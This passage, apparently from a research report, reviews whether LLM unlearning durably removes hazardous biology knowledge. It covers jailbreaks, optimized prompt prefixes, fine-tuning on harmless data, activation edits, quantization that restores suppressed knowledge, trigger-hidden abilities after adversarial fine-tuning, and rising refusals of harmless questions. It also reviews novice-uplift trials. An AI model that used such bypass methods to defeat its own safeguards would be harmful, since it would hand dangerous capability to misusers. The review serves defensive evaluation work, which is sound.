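Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model, so some of the knowledge they seem to recover was not in the model before the test. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Doshi and Stickland's variants, because five solved questions about mathematics or law give the model no information about virology.

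The evidence on translation is mixed. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across languages and scripts. That fits the success of Hindi and Bengali. But Gupta and colleagues got leaks from only 2.95% of their translated questions, and from none in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. They used no jailbreaks here, and they measured leaks by word overlap with the reference answer, a measure they had not checked against human judgement.

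Even within one language, the format of a question can matter a lot. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) assume a deliberately weak attacker who asks simple questions in various formats and uses no jailbreaks. They used facts about 200 famous people and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how far unlearning lowered the probability of the right answer, rather than accuracy. In their first experiment, they trained a model to decline questions about the chosen people. The probability fell by 58% for plain questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% for multiple choice.

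Gradient ascent had a similar weakness, with a fall of 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues explain that training may stop a model from giving "1947" as a certain author's birth year without discouraging the letter A, which may stand for 1947 in a list of options. A casual misuser could exploit this, since anyone can change the format of a question. But multiple choice is less useful than it looks, because the user must already have a short list that contains the right answer, which fill-in-the-blank questions don't require.

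Ye and colleagues' remedy is to change how the model represents the subject itself, rather than the answers it gives, and they report that this carries over much better between formats. Other experiments also favour methods that interfere inside the model:

- *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that placing a conversation before the question brought back some of the knowledge in many models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Models unlearned with RMU hardly changed.
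- In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), the method ELM gave way to simple changes in the prompt. RMU held up, though its answers were erratically formatted, and so did TAR, at some cost in general ability.
- *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found RMU much more robust than its rivals under jailbreak prompts, a difference that ordinary test questions did not reveal.

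The exception is Gupta and colleagues' study, where RMU did worst, but their own manual check supports the RMU figure less than any other. On balance, a provider that wants to hinder people who can only prompt the model has good reason to prefer RMU to gradient ascent or NPO. It should also test with indirect questions, since *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions which reach a fact in several steps often recover it better than direct ones.

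### Whether unlearning spreads to other harmful requests

No developer can list every dangerous request in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested whether unlearning answers to some harmful questions also protects against others. They split 200 harmful requests from a standard collection into 100 for unlearning and 100 for testing. They used no jailbreak prompts in training.

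The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of two kinds of attack on requests that were not in the models' training data. The ready-made jailbreaks are ten templates written by people. PAIR is an automated attack that revises its prompts based on the model's replies. Safe Unlearning is the team's variant of NPO, with some refusal training added.

| Model | Attack | No added defence | RMU | Safe Unlearning |
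|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ready-made jailbreaks | 67.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 80.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Ready-made jailbreaks | 74.2 | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |

This is the most favourable evidence for suppression among the experiments with prompts, because ready-made jailbreaks are what a casual misuser tries. On Llama, unlearning stopped nearly all of them, whereas refusal training on the same 100 requests still let 54.3% through. The undefended models' starting rates may be somewhat inflated, since the team had trained those models further on harmless conversations, which can weaken safety training.

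It isn't obvious why making a model unlearn how to steal would also make it forget how bombs work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful answers resemble one another in their wording, their steps and the activations they produce, so suppressing some also suppresses similar ones. If so, the models learned to avoid a type of answer, which helps a developer who can't foresee every harmful request. It may help less with technical questions about viruses, whose answers resemble ordinary biology.

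The attacks that still worked often involved open-ended requests that draw on no particular body of knowledge, such as one for a post disparaging people with disabilities. Unlearning also raised Llama's refusal rate on 250 harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, from 4.0% to 11.6% with RMU and to 29.6% with Safe Unlearning. RMU did not raise Mistral's refusal rate on these questions.

### Test scores and help with a real task

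A model can score low on a multiple-choice test and still retain a lot of knowledge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes research Anthropic published in November 2026 on 23 unlearned models. Some scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

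A customer could exploit this only with a list of candidate answers and access to the model's probabilities for them. A program can generate the list if the possible answers follow a fixed pattern. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes from a model's logits. A provider can prevent this by withholding logits, and few casual misusers would try it anyway. Dangerous laboratory procedures also don't follow a fixed pattern the way postcodes do.

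A score somewhat above chance can also make a model sound more useful than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the original Llama-3-8B in Doshi and Stickland's experiment had the knowledge to answer 61.3% of the biology questions. After LLMU, with the questions translated into Hindi, it had the knowledge to answer 31.5% of those it attempted. After RMU, with the best prompt variant, the figure was 7.2%.

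Real tasks usually require more than one fact. If a task required five such facts, and the chances of the model knowing each were independent, the original model would know all five 8.7% of the time and the LLMU version 0.3% of the time. Halving the knowledge would cut success on the whole task by a factor of nearly 30. Facts about one subject are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a quiz score can understate how much suppression hinders a novice who relies on the model for every step.

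Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic task, because their models had to write full answers. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, which is easier to establish than whether its instructions would work. None of these experiments had a person try to use what the model wrote.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The five-fact calculation also assumes that the user has no other source for the facts. Someone who lacks two of them can look them up and paste them into the prompt, and the model can then work with all five. Neither removing the knowledge from the weights nor filtering it out of the training data prevents this.

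*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) offers some evidence from a harmless subject. Researchers made language models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them problems that called for the missing algorithm. For 9 of the 20, none of the three models evaluated recovered the algorithm without hints. When the prompt included explicit hints, the unlearned models used them effectively and sometimes solved problems that the original models had almost never solved with the same hint.

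The models also worked out some of the missing algorithms unaided. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 whose problems had difficulty ratings of 2 or 3, but none recovered any of the six rated 4 to 7. The researchers caution that unlearning may have left traces of the algorithms, so some successes may not have been reinventions. Still, a model that can reason may rebuild easy knowledge from what it retains, and stronger models can presumably rebuild more. This is likely to be a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where a model can deduce much from the code itself, than in biology, where many facts come only from experiments.

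The people who wrote the hints knew the algorithms. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to find the equivalent material first, and a novice may not know which papers matter or which details they leave out. Suppression can therefore still slow a novice down. A model with a web search tool removes much of that delay, because it can search for the material. The provider runs the tool and can block some results, but it can't do the same for what users find elsewhere and paste in.

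If RMU does disrupt pasted text as well, it will also fail a virologist who pastes in a paper and asks for a summary.

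## Experiments in which the weights change after unlearning

Customers with access to a fine-tuning API can change the weights that still hold the suppressed knowledge, which they can't do by prompting. Providers also change the weights when they compress a model to run it more cheaply or train it further before release. Researchers have tried such changes on small open models after unlearning, and most of the knowledge has usually come back.

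### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning protects a model any better than refusal training does. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B, the small model from the original WMDP experiments:

- RMU, in the version that Li and colleagues published.
- NPO (negative preference optimization), which makes the forbidden answers less likely than they were in the original model.
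- DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answers on hazardous subjects were refusals, so this version represents ordinary refusal training.

To keep the comparison fair, they trained the DPO version to refuse only on the WMDP subjects. They also counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not hide what the model knew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

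| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Subtracting a direction from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning 1–2% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

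Training on ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO, while the model's general ability fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully. The examples came from the WMDP retain set, which by design shares nothing with the forget set but includes general biology, so they were harmless but not necessarily far from the forgotten subject.

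Unlearning had no consistent advantage over refusal training. NPO was harder to undo by fine-tuning than DPO, but RMU was easier. NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Most of the experiments with prompts favour RMU over NPO, so a provider that offers fine-tuning may want a different method from one that doesn't.

Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do most of what the table describes. For instance, the researchers compared the activations of the original and protected models on hazardous text to find the direction to subtract, then removed it at every layer as the model ran. The fine-tuning results apply to a closed model only if the provider sells fine-tuning.

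The last row is different because the attack is a text prefix, which any customer could type. Łucki and colleagues found the prefix with a modified version of GCG, the automated prompt search that had failed against unlearning in the WMDP paper. They put it before the question instead of after it. RMU adds noise once the model detects a hazardous subject, so they searched for text that would prevent the detection. They optimized the prefix on only six questions, and it worked across the benchmark.

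At least one prompt undoes much of the suppression, but a customer without the gradients would have trouble finding it. The scores also overstate what the prefixes restored. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore the ability to converse.

DPO and NPO gave similar protection against this attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning stopped far more ready-made jailbreaks than refusal training did. These results are compatible, because someone who designs an attack for a particular defence can probably defeat either kind, but a copied prompt that was written to overcome refusals may not work against unlearning. If so, unlearning is better than refusal training mostly against casual misusers, and this advantage would shrink once people began to share prompts written for unlearned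 models.

### Testing for removal

Retraining a model on the forbidden material is a poor test of whether the knowledge was still there, since the model may simply learn it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids the problem:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events.
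2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157).

Learning when one event happened gives a model no information about another, so if accuracy on the remaining facts recovers, the model must have kept them.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

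$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so they report a recovery rate instead:

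$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

They tested Llama-3-8B with RMU, with a form of gradient ascent that includes a retain loss, and with training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, which included historical dates, school and university subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The recovery rate slightly overstates what an attacker recovers because it counts lucky guesses. But if the original model scored 65%, a model that had lost all of this knowledge and guessed among four options would have a recovery rate of only 38%, far below 88%.

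In one experiment, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model did no better than chance on the material it was supposed to keep, but retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

Invented birthdays were an exception. They could not have been in the pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which may be little better than guessing, but after RMU it stayed high. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning thus seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

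If this finding holds beyond one dataset, results on TOFU may make unlearning look more robust than it would be on real hazards, because researchers also teach the model TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning. The finding would also support one of the benefits Li and colleagues expected. A provider may be able to remove dangerous facts that a customer has just trained into a private copy, even if it can only suppress what the model learned in pretraining.

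Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing the knowledge. They prefer to test for removal because nobody can try every jailbreak, and researchers who try only some tend to overestimate a model's resistance.

### Whether newer methods do better

Several methods are designed to withstand fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model trained with one of them, RepNoise, after searching more widely for good training settings. Another, TAR, resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks that Che and colleagues tried, but their TAR models could barely write fluent text.

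The best result so far comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They start from the observation that a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the few dominant directions, and retraining quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses after $T$ steps of retraining is roughly

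$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along the second.

Their method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), leaves the dominant directions out of the forget loss, which pushes the changes into the other directions. It works best combined with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the weight updates in a similar way. The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B under Deeb and Roger's test. "MLP Breaking" is the underlying forget loss, which disrupts the outputs of certain components inside each layer.

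| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With both techniques, the model scored close to chance even after retraining and lost almost none of its general ability. Cybersecurity was harder, and the model scored 31.6% after retraining. These results challenge the inherency position because MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU all work through gradient updates after training.

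But they don't refute it. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because learning to answer some questions would then not help the model answer the others. MCU may do something close to this, since Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as the ones that store information specific to individual samples. They leave jailbreaks and compression to future work.

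A provider with a fine-tuning API needs the suppression to survive its customers' ordinary training. Whether the knowledge is gone or only well hidden matters less. Suppression by RMU and NPO does not survive such training, but a method that survives retraining on hundreds of closely related questions has a good chance of doing so.

### What harmless customer data can undo

The ten examples in Łucki and colleagues' experiment included general biology, so it doesn't show whether training on a subject far from biology has the same effect. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project write-up from an AI safety course, describes fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The test used six published versions of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. After fine-tuning, the RMU version's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original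 model's 73.2%. An NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. The most resistant version gained only about five points, but it had also lost much of its general ability during unlearning.

The author scored the recovered answers and also read samples of them. In two RMU versions whose knowledge had returned through changes to the activations, only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers had reasoning that supported them. A smaller check after the maths training showed a similar pattern. Muddled reasoning also appeared in answers that had been correct all along, so some of it was damage from the unlearning itself. A restored score of 69.5% therefore probably overstates how helpful the model had become.

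Even so, this experiment rules out screening customers' training data as a defence. A provider can check for texts about pathogens, but no sensible filter would block school maths. Customers who upload maths problems may not realise that they are restoring the suppressed knowledge.

Fine-tuning through a commercial API has undone refusal training. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten explicitly harmful examples, for $0.20 through OpenAI's API, overrode many of its safety guardrails. The model then helped with kinds of harm that the examples had not covered. Ten examples is also the minimum OpenAI accepts, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

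The experiments on unlearning used small open models, so they can't show exactly what would happen to a large commercial one. But there is little reason to expect commercial fine-tuning to change a model less. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, many more than Łucki and colleagues needed. Like Łucki and colleagues, Google's service trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.

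### What a provider can do about fine-tuning

The surest protection is not selling fine-tuning on the strongest models, and in late 2026 the large providers' policies on this are diverging. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organizations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires those models on 14 January.

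By then, the fine-tuning service had fallen well behind OpenAI's best models. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini as open to tuning in May. Tessl, which makes tools for software developers, links the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning, so safety may not be the reason.

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, and that customers can keep training a copy they have already tuned. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, was in preview that autumn. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and Google had already released Gemini 4 models by then. Delaying fine-tuning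 in this way keeps customers from altering the newest models, but it helps only if the older ones don't know enough to be dangerous.

A provider that sells fine-tuning can vet its customers. Vetting deters people who want to restore dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't stop customers from restoring it by accident. It also doesn't screen the customers' users. A reputable company might fine-tune a model on maths problems and put it in a tutoring app, giving the public access to a model that can explain virology again.

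Companies that sell fine-tuning already commonly screen the training data and test the tuned model. Microsoft scans the data for fine-tuning jobs on its Azure cloud service and stops a job if it finds too much harmful content. It then tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs similar checks, which sometimes block harmless work. One customer complained in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed OpenAI's safety tests and then failed them with identical settings. OpenAI answered that it had changed its system to prevent this.

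A test for harmful responses may miss restored knowledge, because a tuned copy can refuse every openly harmful request and yet know far more virology than it did before. The provider would also have to test what the copy knows, and if the reversal is accidental, a rise from 28% to 60% on WMDP would be easy to spot. Deliberate reversals are harder to catch. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that attackers can use innocuous-looking data and train the copy to show its dangerous abilities only in response to a secret trigger.

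If ordinary data routinely reverses the suppression, a provider that rejects every copy in which tests detect the knowledge would turn away a large share of honest customers. The provider would have to repair those copies instead, by unlearning again after each job, as Li and colleagues proposed.

Finally, the provider can keep its output classifiers running on fine-tuned copies. A classifier that is a separate model works on any copy, because customers' training doesn't change it. Probes that read the main model's activations need more care, since fine-tuning changes those activations. Classifiers would often be the main protection on a fine-tuned copy. Suppression adds almost no protection there unless the provider has a method that survives fine-tuning or repeats the unlearning after each fine-tuning job.

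### Changes that the provider makes itself

Suppression can also fail without any customer involvement. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of them. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.43, both round to 0.4 and the change is lost.

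*Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* measured how compressing a model's weights affects unlearning. After unlearning with methods designed to protect its other abilities, a model retained on average 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Compressing the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%. These methods are especially vulnerable because they make only small changes to the weights.

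Reversal by compression is easier to prevent than reversal by customers, since the provider decides when to compress and can test the result. The risk is mainly organizational. If one team unlearns and tests the full model and another compresses it for customers, the company may approve one set of weights and serve another, so the safety tests have to cover the version that answers requests.

Deciding whether to unlearn before or after other training is a harder problem. If ten examples or a set of maths problems can undo unlearning, a routine update to the model probably can too, which suggests that unlearning should come last. But unlearning can damage refusal training. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the original Llama-3-8B refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests. One unlearned version refused none of them, and the RMU version also refused less often than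 the original.

Unlearning last may therefore weaken the model's refusals, while finishing with refusal training may restore the knowledge. A provider could train for both at once, or alternate between them and test after each round. In either case it should measure refusals on all kinds of harmful requests, including those unrelated to the unlearned subject, because a model that no longer explains virology but now helps with fraud could do more harm than before.

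### Low scores in safety evaluations

Developers use tests of dangerous knowledge to decide which safeguards a model needs. If they run the tests after unlearning, they may conclude from a low score that the model is harmless. They might then leave out output classifiers or spend less on protecting the weights, even though a thief could restore the knowledge. The level of security should depend on what the model knew before unlearning.

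Looking at the activations doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues' probes had found little knowledge in an RMU model, and Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with the logit lens, a technique that converts each layer's activations into an answer. At its best layer, it scored 31.8% on the RMU version and 48.2% on the DPO version. This suggested that RMU had removed much more knowledge than refusal training with DPO had, but fine-tuning brought back more in the RMU version than in the DPO version. As Deeb and Roger point out, probes can find only knowledge that reaches the activations, and the weights may hold more.

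Che and colleagues therefore propose testing models by altering them. They borrow the idea from structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst that exists. They can attack the weights and activations to look for weaknesses that nobody has yet found a prompt to exploit.

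The table gives their results on WMDP biology for the best version of Llama-3-8B that each unlearning method produced. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of written answers.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
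| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Excluding GradDiff and TAR, whose models barely functioned, the average score was 33.5% under the best prompt attack and 64.5% under the best attack on the weights or activations. This gap is the main reason for optimism about suppression behind an API. Brief fine-tuning removed the models' protection, in many cases mostly within a single step, but five different prompt attacks recovered little knowledge from the same models.

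The prompt figures may be too low, though. Che and colleagues used existing attacks, while Łucki and colleagues designed theirs to defeat unlearning and raised an RMU model's score to 53.9% with only a prefix. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different base models, but it suggests that a determined attacker could do considerably better than the table shows.

To test how well attacks on the weights predict the effects of untried prompts, the team used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute whose details most members did not know. On 60 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as this attack did. Some of the other attacks on the weights also helped predict which models were most vulnerable to it, although less well than they had predicted vulnerability to the published prompt attacks.

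Feng and colleagues object that some tests of recovery put new information into the model, and this partly applies here. Che and colleagues' strongest fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, which in some runs came from the forget set, so the models may have learned part of what they appeared to recover. But new information can't explain recovery after training on school maths, or on historical dates unconnected to the ones in the test. It probably inflates some of the figures without changing the general result.

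Prompt attacks, preferably ones designed for the unlearning method in use, are a better guide than fine-tuning to what customers can get from a closed model today. Fine-tuning shows how much knowledge remains, which helps the provider decide how carefully to guard the weights and whom to allow to train a copy.

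## Evidence on whom a higher cost would stop

A provider that suppresses knowledge takes away, at most, the help that the model would otherwise have given. If $n$ people attempt something harmful, and each succeeds with probability $p_{\text{model}}$ using an unrestricted model and $p_{\text{search}}$ using only a search engine, then perfect suppression prevents about

$$n\,(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{search}})$$

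successes. Researchers have estimated the difference in brackets for people with little training in biology, by giving some of them a model and others only the internet.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods. The researchers randomly allowed 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to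 use only the internet.

Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference could be chance. That group also got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

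So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For the core tasks, the top of the estimated range is 2.35 times the internet group's success rate, or about 15.5% instead of 6.6%. Perfect suppression of mid-2025 models would have prevented about nine successes per 100 novices at that upper limit, and about two at the central estimate.

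Models help far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems from eight collections, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert scores existed for four of the collections, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the participants weren't getting the models' full benefit.

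By that measure, suppression could remove a lot. It might also have added protection beyond the safeguards of the time, since 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. However, some participants had experience testing language models, and a benchmark question looks more innocent than a request for help with an attack. A misuser would also need more than correct answers to questions someone else wrote.

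In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights came closer to testing the real concern by having non-experts write plans for mass-casualty attacks. For biological weapons, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have a degree in one. Some planned with a model and others with a search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. The instructions in the model-assisted plans sometimes matched those of an expert teacher, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon had a stake in the results because it used them in deciding how to deploy the model, though the blind grading makes bias less of a worry.

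These people were much more persistent than a casual misuser. If more than 90% of novices fail with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and unrestricted models, someone who spends an evening with a copied jailbreak will almost certainly not make a virus. So in biology, suppression most reliably stops the people who would have done the least harm. In the cost model, casual misusers of biology should have a harm weight close to zero, unless there are enormous numbers of them.

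But some casual misusers may become persistent if their first attempts go well. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the participants with models started more of the tasks and submitted their first requests for materials sooner. A suppressed model could discourage such a person at the first step, before they do anything the police or a supplier could notice. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

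Even a large effect in the laboratory would have a smaller effect on outbreaks, because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a doubled risk would be reason enough to want suppression.

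### Whether missing laboratory skill stops novices anyway

Many biologists attribute results like these to tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. A novice may read good instructions and still contaminate the cultures. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, suppressing a model's knowledge adds little protection, because the novice would have failed even if the model shared it. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this view, since video shows hand movements better than text does.

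Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this barrier is overrated. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and they object to treating very different skills as one. Their estimates of how long each takes to learn range from days to years:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
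| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but maintain that the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some teenagers grow gene-edited bacteria at home. The two sides therefore disagree about which skills a dangerous project requires, and neither can settle that with an open experiment.

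The Boston trial gives some support to both. Growing cells was expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. But the trial's eight weeks fall within the time that Jia and colleagues allow for learning to carry out a protocol, and hardly anyone completed the core tasks. The participants also faced an easier task than a real attacker, who would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the separate steps into one project.

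A reanalysis of the same trial suggests that poor manual technique was not the only problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, 2026) examines the cloning task, in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. Choosing the pieces is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had chosen correctly. Since only 12 finished the task, poor technique looked like the main cause of failure.

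But many of the 56 had requested some wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The laboratory success rate was therefore closer to 41% (12 of 29) than to 21% (12 of 56). The models often gave wrong advice, particularly in response to poorly written prompts. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the same trial might find a larger benefit today.

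This finding is alarming for AI risk but moderately encouraging for suppression. The mid-2025 models were, in effect, unreliable advisers on cloning, as a suppressed model would be, and their users chose the right materials about as often as people with only the internet did. If bad advice held novices back in 2025, deliberately keeping a 2026 model's advice bad might do so again. Suppression can prevent more if SecureBio is right that lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping novices.

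The UK AI Security Institute's results also suggest that knowledge matters. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and it checked feasibility in a laboratory. It also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but this is weaker evidence because some novices in Boston succeeded without one.

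A model may matter most to people whose skill lies between a novice's and an expert's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in 2026, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much a model helped with growing cells, but their participants had so little experience that we can infer little about graduates from the comparison. A biology graduate already has much of the manual skill and may lack only specialized knowledge, which is what suppression withholds. But the same graduate would also know which papers to paste into the prompt to supply that knowledge.

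### The scientists whom Anthropic caught

Trials show what recruited volunteers can do, while providers see what people actually attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat intelligence report of September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company doesn't allege that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries:

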